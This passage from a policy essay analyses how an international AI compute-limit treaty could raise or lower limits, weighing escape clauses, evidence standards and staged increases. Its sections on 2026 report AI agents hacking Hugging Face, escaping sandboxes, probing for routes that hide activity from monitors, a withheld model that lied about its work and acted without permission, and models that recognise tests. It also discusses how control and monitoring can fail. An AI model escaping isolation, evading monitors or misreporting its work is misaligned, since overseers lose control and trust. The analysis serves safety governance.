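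In the model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers each period. Each would like to protect its own industry while the other stays open, but both do better if both stay open than if neither does. Each period, an unpredictable political shock strengthens or weakens domestic firms' demands for protection. A country can use the clause to raise its barriers for that period if it pays the penalty. The other country doesn't retaliate, and both then go back to cooperating.

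To illustrate why the size of the penalty matters, suppose the future of the agreement is worth 30 to a country, and a breach is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 40 in a crisis.

| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Complies | Breaks the agreement, which ends |
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 10 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
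| 35 | Complies | Breaks the agreement, which ends |

Any penalty between 2 and 30 works. Below 2, the country uses the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. Above 30, the country does better by leaving the agreement than by using the clause. Accepting the penalty also shows the other country that the government means to comply in future. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the case where each government alone knows how much pressure it faces. A penalty should be useful there as well, because a government that is exaggerating a crisis has less reason to accept it.

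Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjecture that states want more flexible agreements when the future is uncertain and when they disagree about how to divide the gains. Both conditions hold for AI. Expiry dates and planned renegotiations also make a treaty flexible, but Rosendorff and Milner think they are more burdensome than escape clauses. That counts somewhat against Finke's plan for a five-year agreement.

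A compute treaty can't copy the trade clause, though. A country's partners lose some sales if it raises its tariffs for a year, but they may lose everything if it trains AI without a compute limit for that long, and no later penalty would make up for that. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no escape clause either.

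The closest safe equivalents are an exemption for one supervised run and an increase approved by the body, and a treaty could attach conditions to both. Under world trade rules, a country that raises one barrier is expected to lower another, so that its partners are no worse off. Similarly, a state that wants an exemption could pay for the inspections and share the resulting model's benefits with the other parties. The published drafts require nothing in return for a request, so a government under pressure from its developers has no reason not to ask at every meeting.

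### Would permanent cuts drive states away?

The losses from a permanent cut build up for as long as a state stays in the treaty. A state that loses 10 units a year from the cut and would lose 100 by leaving will stay if it expects the body to reverse the cut after four years, because its total loss would be 40. If it expects the cut to last twenty years, it would lose 200 by staying, so leaving looks better.

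Under the 2025 drafts, leaving the treaty would soon stop looking better than staying, because a state that left would lose its large chip clusters and could not carry on as Japan did after it quit the whaling commission. Permanent cuts are therefore more likely to lead to secret violations, or to vetoes of the next cut, than to formal withdrawal.

A treaty that is hard to leave could also deter states from joining, since they would examine it more carefully first. Rosendorff and Milner cite a finding by the political scientist James Fearon that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms the longer they expect to be bound by them. If the body could only lower limits, states would bargain hardest over the opening limit, and a government that would have accepted 10^24 FLOP with some chance of an increase might hold out for 10^25. The rule that seems stricter could then produce an opening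 limit ten times higher, and the treaty may stay looser for years if the body is slow to lower it.

With a treaty ceiling, governments can disagree about the ceiling and still agree on a low opening limit. But a cautious government might stay out of a treaty with two-way authority because it fears that others will outvote it and raise the limit. It would have good reason to worry under the If Anyone Builds It draft, where eight votes are enough. The United States or China would have much less reason to worry under the two-veto rule.

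For most other countries, the revision clause would probably matter less than how the treaty treats members and outsiders. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and helping poorer members with costs. Under its proposal, outsiders could not buy advanced chips and would face import bans on their AI services. Only a few companies in a few countries can make those chips, so most states could not carry out large training runs by staying outside the treaty, whatever happened to the limit.

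### Who gains from a rise?

Leading developers have the money, chips and experience to use a higher limit first. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, one of 10^26 FLOP would cost around 100 million at the same prices. Many universities and small companies could train at the lower limit but not at the higher one, so some of them might prefer the limit to stay where it is.

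But leading developers also own models that they trained before the treaty, and the drafts would let people keep using those judged safe. If the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model to rival one trained with 10^26 FLOP. A freeze would therefore protect the incumbents' products from new competition.

If a leading state and a trailing one could each veto a rise, they could deadlock even if both thought a rise was safe. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would let the trailing state catch up but give the leader relatively little it didn't already have. A rise to 10^27 would be worth more to the leader, whose developers would get there first, and the trailing state might object. If each state vetoed the rise that favored the other, neither would pass. Commercial rivalry therefore doesn't always create pressure to relax the limit, though it surely would if one state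 controlled the votes.

Chip makers would benefit from a higher limit because they sell to both leading and trailing developers, who would build larger clusters. They would keep some sales even without an increase, because developers need chips to run existing models and the limit applies to each training run, not to total compute. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a supply chain with mostly American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer, a single Dutch maker of essential machines, and memory companies in South Korea and the United States. Governments without a leading AI developer may therefore still want the limit raised to help their exporters.

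The revision rule mainly affects when these groups spend their money. If a cut would cost an industry $1 billion a year, preventing it is worth up to $4 billion if the industry expects a reversal after four years, and up to $20 billion if the cut will last twenty years. Under one-way authority, the groups would spend most of that money on stopping cuts before they became permanent. The US government dropped its motor standard at that stage. Under two-way authority, they would have less at stake in each vote but more votes to fight over.

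### Developers' own limits in 2026

No state has yet been bound by a compute treaty, but two leading developers revised their self-imposed limits several times in 2026. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

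In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the pledge had an escape clause with very little penalty for using it. Anthropic had written the rule, could rewrite it, and owed nobody compensation. It still risked some damage to its reputation, which matters in this business, but that wasn't enough to save the pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits choose the company for its responsible practices and that rivals often copy those practices to compete for staff.

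OpenAI tightened its limits after a group of its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It required stronger isolation from the internet and more evidence that its models behave as intended. It also expanded automated monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed for whatever is monitored.

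On 20 September a model used a configuration error to escape its closed environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training again until 1 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its defences. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their enclosures and reached the live internet, but found no trivial route there that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported them to the software's maintainers.

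This supports the prediction about safety research. OpenAI wanted to train but could not do so on its own terms until it had improved its security, so it put a great deal of work into that. It now includes such attacks in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

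The end of the pause also shows why a developer should not be the one to judge whether its own defences are good enough. OpenAI made that decision itself and announced the restart three weeks later. The day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported finding several more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI may well have been right to resume, but outsiders had to take much of its argument on trust.

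OpenAI did not go back to the old rules, however. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. The restriction can therefore be reversed, but there is no published test for reversing it. The same is true of the limits in the 2025 treaties.

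### Pacing development without a treaty

In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which was the one step it could take alone.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says it may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei calls the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced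 AI models to improve safety*, and says no incident prompted the six-week postponement.

This is an exception to the idea that developers slow down only when something has gone wrong or everyone else slows down too. It also fits the prediction about readiness. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up part of the lost time, and that Anthropic is moving well over a hundred employees to safety, security and related work. They remain on the payroll and could presumably move back in January. A company that expects to resume in six weeks has good reason to keep them, so this is weak evidence of what it would do under a limit that might last for decades.

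Sceptics question how much the delay cost Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also buying that day. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blog finds that disclosure fairly believable because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Legal liability could also help with efficiency gains, which a developer is more likely to report if its managers are personally liable for a false return.

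OpenAI has proposed something closer to two-way authority. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on that measure.

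A limit on measured capability would remove one reason to hide an efficient algorithm, because discovering one would no longer reduce the amount of computation allowed. But developers could hide or understate their test results, and they would learn whether they had crossed the threshold only after doing some of the training. OpenAI's offer to publish is welcome, but it is weak evidence that developers would report honestly under a treaty, because no limit currently tightens when the figure improves.

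Both companies also want rules that bind their rivals. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei wants a federal law that, according to Tech Trenches, would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A developer that already has safeguards gains when its competitors must adopt them too, so these requests could reflect sincere concern, self-interest, or both. Leading developers sometimes lobby for stricter limits, at least when they expect to help write them.

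These voluntary limits are most useful as evidence of what happens without a treaty. A developer sets its own conditions, can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same, and changes the conditions when they become too burdensome or aren't strict enough. A treaty would bind the rivals and give the decision to someone else, which should weaken the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's February rewrite. Some pressure would remain because governments compete as well, and a body that could raise limits as well as lower them could face the same pressure from its members that Anthropic faced from its market.

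Pauses could also affect whether a treaty comes about. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. A pause would show this only if China could verify it, and China could not verify either company's pause in 2026.

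## What evidence should be enough to raise the limit?

The published proposals mostly set conditions for ending a halt on superintelligence, and hardly any set conditions for a modest increase in the compute limit. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP requires evidence about systems of that size, while ending the halt requires knowing how to control systems far more capable than any that exist. If a treaty body required proof about superintelligence before every small increase, it would have to keep the limit unchanged until it was ready to remove it entirely.

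### The published conditions

Under Miotti's draft, the agency needs "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely to raise the limit. The preamble adds that the international community should first be confident that people can control such systems and that governments have the necessary rules. The draft doesn't give the agency a test to apply, so two honest experts could read the same results and disagree about whether they were compelling.

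Aguirre's proposal has a much higher training cap, 10^27 FLOP, and a second cap on how fast a model may compute while running. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, an international agency could raise the cap if this was safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". A mathematical proof is easy to check, because a computer can verify every step, but it covers only the property that someone has written down. Engineers might prove that a program never opens a certain file, but nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a formula. If the agency read this condition strictly, the cap could stay in place forever. For highly capable systems below the cap, Aguirre asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. That standard is more workable for a small increase because it sets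 a maximum level of risk.

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting restrictions, and leave the details open:

- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

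World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first.

The shortest list of conditions comes from a public statement of October 2025, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build and control it safely, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Surveys could measure both, but the statement does not specify how large a majority is enough or which scientists count. In poll results quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent of respondents wanted proof before anyone develops superhuman AI, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

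| Proposal | What a body could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Nothing specific | What counts as compelling |
| Keep the Future Human | The proof | Whether the proven property amounts to safety |
| Scher and colleagues | The length of the record, and whether the controls and the project exist | Whether the solved problems resemble the dangerous ones |
| Future of Life Institute | Surveys of scientists and the public | Whose opinion counts, and how much agreement is enough |

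*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would have to meet requirements instead of facing a ban. The treaty body would then never have to raise a limit, but it would have to judge the evidence for every large run.

### How small must the risk be?

Suppose an increase brings a benefit *B* if the larger systems are safe and a loss *L* if they are not, and the probability that they are not is *p*. The expected value of the increase is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

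The break-even probability is about 9 per cent if the loss is ten times the benefit, and about 0.1 per cent if it is a thousand times the benefit. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and call even that unacceptable. At 10 per cent, raising the limit would be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than a ninth of the loss.

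Tests must be very good to lower the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Suppose experts initially put the chance that the larger systems are dangerous at 10 per cent, and suppose safe systems always pass the tests. If the tests miss a share *m* of dangerous systems, the probability of danger after a pass is 0.1*m*/(0.1*m* + 0.9). To bring this below 0.1 per cent, the tests must miss fewer than 1 dangerous system in 100. Two independent tests that each miss 1 in 10 fall just short, and three are easily enough.

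Tests of AI systems may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a dangerous system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well in every test. Then no number of passed tests can bring the probability that the system is dangerous below about 0.22 per cent. The body would need evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves in tests, such as evidence from inside the model's network.

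### What a delay is worth and what it costs

The break-even figure compares raising the limit now with never raising it. The body can also wait a year and learn more, which makes the standard stricter. Suppose waiting a year loses a share *c* of the benefit *B*, and research has a chance *r* of showing in that time whether the systems are dangerous. Waiting then gives up about *cB*, but it prevents the loss *L* if the systems are dangerous and the research shows it, which has probability *pr*. The body should therefore raise the limit now only if *p* is below both *cB*/(*rL*) and the break-even figure.

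With *L* a thousand times *B*, and a year's wait costing 5 per cent of the benefit, the highest acceptable probabilities are:

| Chance that a year of research settles the question | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.005% |

Given these figures, the same risk may be too high early in a halt, when research is moving quickly, and acceptable later, when researchers would learn little from another year.

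A long delay can also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Suppose that keeping the present limit carries a 1 per cent chance of the same catastrophe, because of secret projects or a collapse of the treaty, and that an increase would remove this chance. The break-even probability then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent, almost entirely because of the avoided catastrophe rather than the benefits of better AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an increase would remove the danger, but more chips and more capable models might help a covert project instead.

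#### Disputed inputs

Critics dispute nearly every number in this calculation. A commenter on *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* points out that some experts think alignment is almost impossible, while others think it is probably achievable with reasonable care. The treaty body cannot settle this by averaging their estimates, because the average of 1 and 50 per cent is far above break-even whichever group is right.

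The same commenter argues that a shutdown looks worse to people who do not give great weight to future generations. Many decision-makers are old, and a long halt might mean that they die before AI can improve medicine. Suppose someone expects to live another 20 years, cares only about that, and thinks safe superintelligence would add 20 more. The possible loss then equals the possible gain, so the break-even probability is 50 per cent. Someone who counts all future generations would put it far below 0.1 per cent. Safety tests will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values. But it matters much less for a modest increase in the limit, because nobody would expect that to give them another 20 years of life.

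Others doubt that researchers would learn much by waiting. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from 2023, argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. According to the essay, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. If a halt brought back those conditions, *r* would be close to zero. But the agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models, which are far better to study than those available in 2020. The essay's example is therefore a stronger argument against restricting safety experiments than against a compute limit.

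### The dispute over an exit plan

Some readers who favour slowing AI down complained that the agreement by Scher and colleagues had no exit plan. They wanted a deal that lets AI advance slowly, with each increase depending on a credible safety case. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out such a plan, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It also includes a longer halt as an alternative, which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says might be better.

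A defender of the agreement replied that it does have an exit, because it creates a body that can change the rules and use its judgement once people start producing credible safety cases. The defender thought anything more specific would be guesswork, and that the details were better left to people who will know more. The critics answered that a body approving new development this way would be following their plan anyway. They thought people could already work out roughly which kinds of safety case might succeed, and they objected that the agreement would slow the research needed to make one. Some of them had run war games in which such deals often broke down, so they did not want to rely on having decades to work out the criteria.

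The defender is right about technical tests. A test written in 2026 would probably be useless for the systems of 2040. But several parts of the standard do not depend on future science, and the parties could fix them when they negotiate:

- the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe
- the rule that whoever wants the increase must supply the evidence
- the treaty body's right to see every test result, including the failures
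- a minimum period between publishing a test and using it

Setting the standards of evidence early would make it harder for a treaty body under pressure to choose one that the available evidence happens to meet. It would also give safety researchers a goal.

Developers want a say in the standard too. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's view that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". OpenAI also holds that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Their experience would be useful in designing tests, but they should not decide what counts as a pass, because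 they would profit from a higher limit.

#### Is containing an untrusted system enough?

The critics of the agreement also thought that safety cases based on control could be sufficient. Such a case accepts that the system may be hostile and argues that isolation, limited permissions and monitoring would still stop it from doing serious harm. If this works, researchers can get useful safety work out of systems they do not trust, and learn more than they could from weaker ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems will be either aligned or controllable, and think it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

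Both supporters and opponents of raising the limit can cite OpenAI's experience in 2026. When the company replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached the point of breaching Hugging Face's systems. In September, monitors flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The September case is better evidence that the monitoring works, since OpenAI built it with the July attack in mind. But the September case also shows that the isolation failed, and OpenAI had to rely on monitoring to catch the escape.

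Several layers of protection can in principle greatly reduce the risk. If isolation fails in 1 case in 100 and monitoring misses 1 escape in 20, both fail in 1 case in 2,000. That holds only if the failures are unrelated, and a system able to escape isolation may also be able to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models.

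A convincing control case could justify an exemption for a supervised experiment, but not a general increase in the limit. It describes one facility with particular staff and software, while a higher limit lets every developer train larger models and release them. To raise the limit for everyone, the body would need evidence that the models are safe outside such a facility, or a rule that keeps all of them inside such facilities.

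### What the evidence of 2026 could support

Safety cases are already in use but immature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds earlier work valuable for thinking about the risks of deployment, and argues that developers need to consider risks throughout a system's life. It presents a safety case as a diagram that anyone can trace from the top-level claim to the evidence for each part. This would suit a treaty body, because a government that rejected the conclusion could point to the part of the argument it found weak.

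OpenAI's guidelines from September cover less than that. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A treaty could copy two of their measures. Developers should keep unalterable records of what agents do, and should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and stop training if that recognition reaches a set level. In November the company wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during the research phase, so it relies heavily on security and isolation then.

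#### Monitoring what models think

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of deception. OpenAI calls a model monitorable if monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first proposed capability threshold to focus on monitorability. A treaty body could measure this by giving monitors records of known misbehaviour and counting how many cases they catch.

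OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a good monitoring score for models trained with 10^24 FLOP would overstate how well monitors would do at 10^25. The body would have to repeat the measurement at each new level rather than rely on a trend.

The capability thresholds are also hard to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

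GPT-6.1 Astra is another warning against extrapolating from one model's safety record to the next version. OpenAI withheld the model in September after tests showed that it was less well aligned than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. However, the tests did find the problem before release, which is what a treaty body would need them to do.

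#### Alignment research by machines

The year's most encouraging results concern automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. People would face a similar problem with a superintelligence, but the agents worked on a well-defined version of it.

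In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and used the scores to improve them. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had not been trying to pass and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

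Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, AI agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards.

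These results should raise estimates of *r*, the chance that waiting proves worthwhile, because they suggest that research on measurable faults could go much faster. They are weaker evidence on whether an increase is safe now. Most of the models were tiny by current standards, and getting 85 per cent of the way to a perfect score on deception leaves some deception. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies evaluation as a central difficulty, since people have to judge the work of a system that may be wrong, or may be scheming, in ways they cannot see. The faults that would make an increase catastrophic are probably hidden in the same way.

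#### How far experience can justify an increase

Existing evidence supports one increase fairly well, from the opening limit of 10^24 FLOP to 4 × 10^24. People have for years run models trained with more computation than the opening limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. If the treaty froze algorithms at the level of those models, the higher limit would permit little that the world has not already experienced.

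The argument fails if algorithms have improved in the meantime. It also does not apply to the frontier, where agents broke out of their test environments several times in 2026. The present evidence for raising the limit into that range falls far short of a 0.1 per cent standard, but it could support closely supervised experiments, which might produce better evidence.

### Raising the limit in steps

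A body that has good but incomplete evidence can raise the limit a little, watch what happens and lower it again if necessary, much as American regulators relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA in stages. While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August, the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

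The steps have to be small because abilities can appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites a finding by Olsson and colleagues that one important ability, learning from examples within a prompt, emerged fully as compute increased fivefold. It concludes that the risks could change within a threefold increase or less. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. If each step doubled the limit, raising it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would take four steps.

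"Effective" compute includes gains from better algorithms, and a treaty should measure changes to its limit the same way. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year when the body wants permitted capability only to double, the body has to cut the limit by a third, from 10^24 to about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling the FLOP limit that year would increase permitted effective compute sixfold.

For one step, the body might publish its tests and the results that would end the trial, then raise the limit to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for twelve months. Developers could train at the new level only in supervised facilities and would have to keep the finished weights there. Inspectors would test each model during and after training. The old limit would return at once if a model failed a critical test, if monitoring fell below a set standard or if someone found a much more efficient algorithm. It would also return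 after twelve months unless whoever has the power to raise the limit voted to keep the new one.

OpenAI uses a similar default on a much shorter timescale. When its monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reports at regular intervals, at set levels of compute, and whenever a worrying capability appears.

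A year without a serious incident would not prove much by itself. If 300 runs finish without one, the usual 95 per cent bound still allows a true rate of 1 per cent per run. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 incident-free runs, and the break-even figure applies to the whole increase, not to each run. Inspectors should therefore use the trial to look for early signs of danger, such as deception or attempts to evade monitoring, as well as counting incident-free months.

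#### What going back cannot undo

Automatic reversal helps only with harms that develop slowly enough for someone to notice. If it prevented half of the possible catastrophes, the break-even probability would double, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The treaty body would still need the rest of the evidence before raising the limit.

| Hazard | What happens when the old limit returns | What could reduce the hazard beforehand |
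|---|---|---|
| A system escapes human control | Nothing changes | Stronger evidence before the trial |
| Someone copies the weights | The copies still work | Keeping all weights in supervised facilities |
| Developers discover better methods | They still know them | Limits on publication |
| A fault stays hidden during the trial | The model remains in use unless the treaty also covers use | Further tests before any release |
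| Companies build more data centres | The chips remain | A ban on adding capacity during the trial |

Under *AI 2040*'s plan, frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Outsiders could then check the safety claims, but they could also learn how to train dangerous systems with less compute. As a compromise, those running a trial could give inspectors from several governments full access and publish only the test results.

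The extra chips would matter most if the treaty later collapsed, because both sides could then race with far more computing power than they had at the start. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines whether a threat to destroy each other's data centres would deter such a race. If the United States broke the deal, China could either join the race or destroy data centres on both sides, which would certainly do China enormous harm. Destroying them would not put the two countries level, because the United States would already be ahead and could move its models and algorithms elsewhere first. China might well decide to race, so the threat is a poor reason to let capacity grow during a trial.
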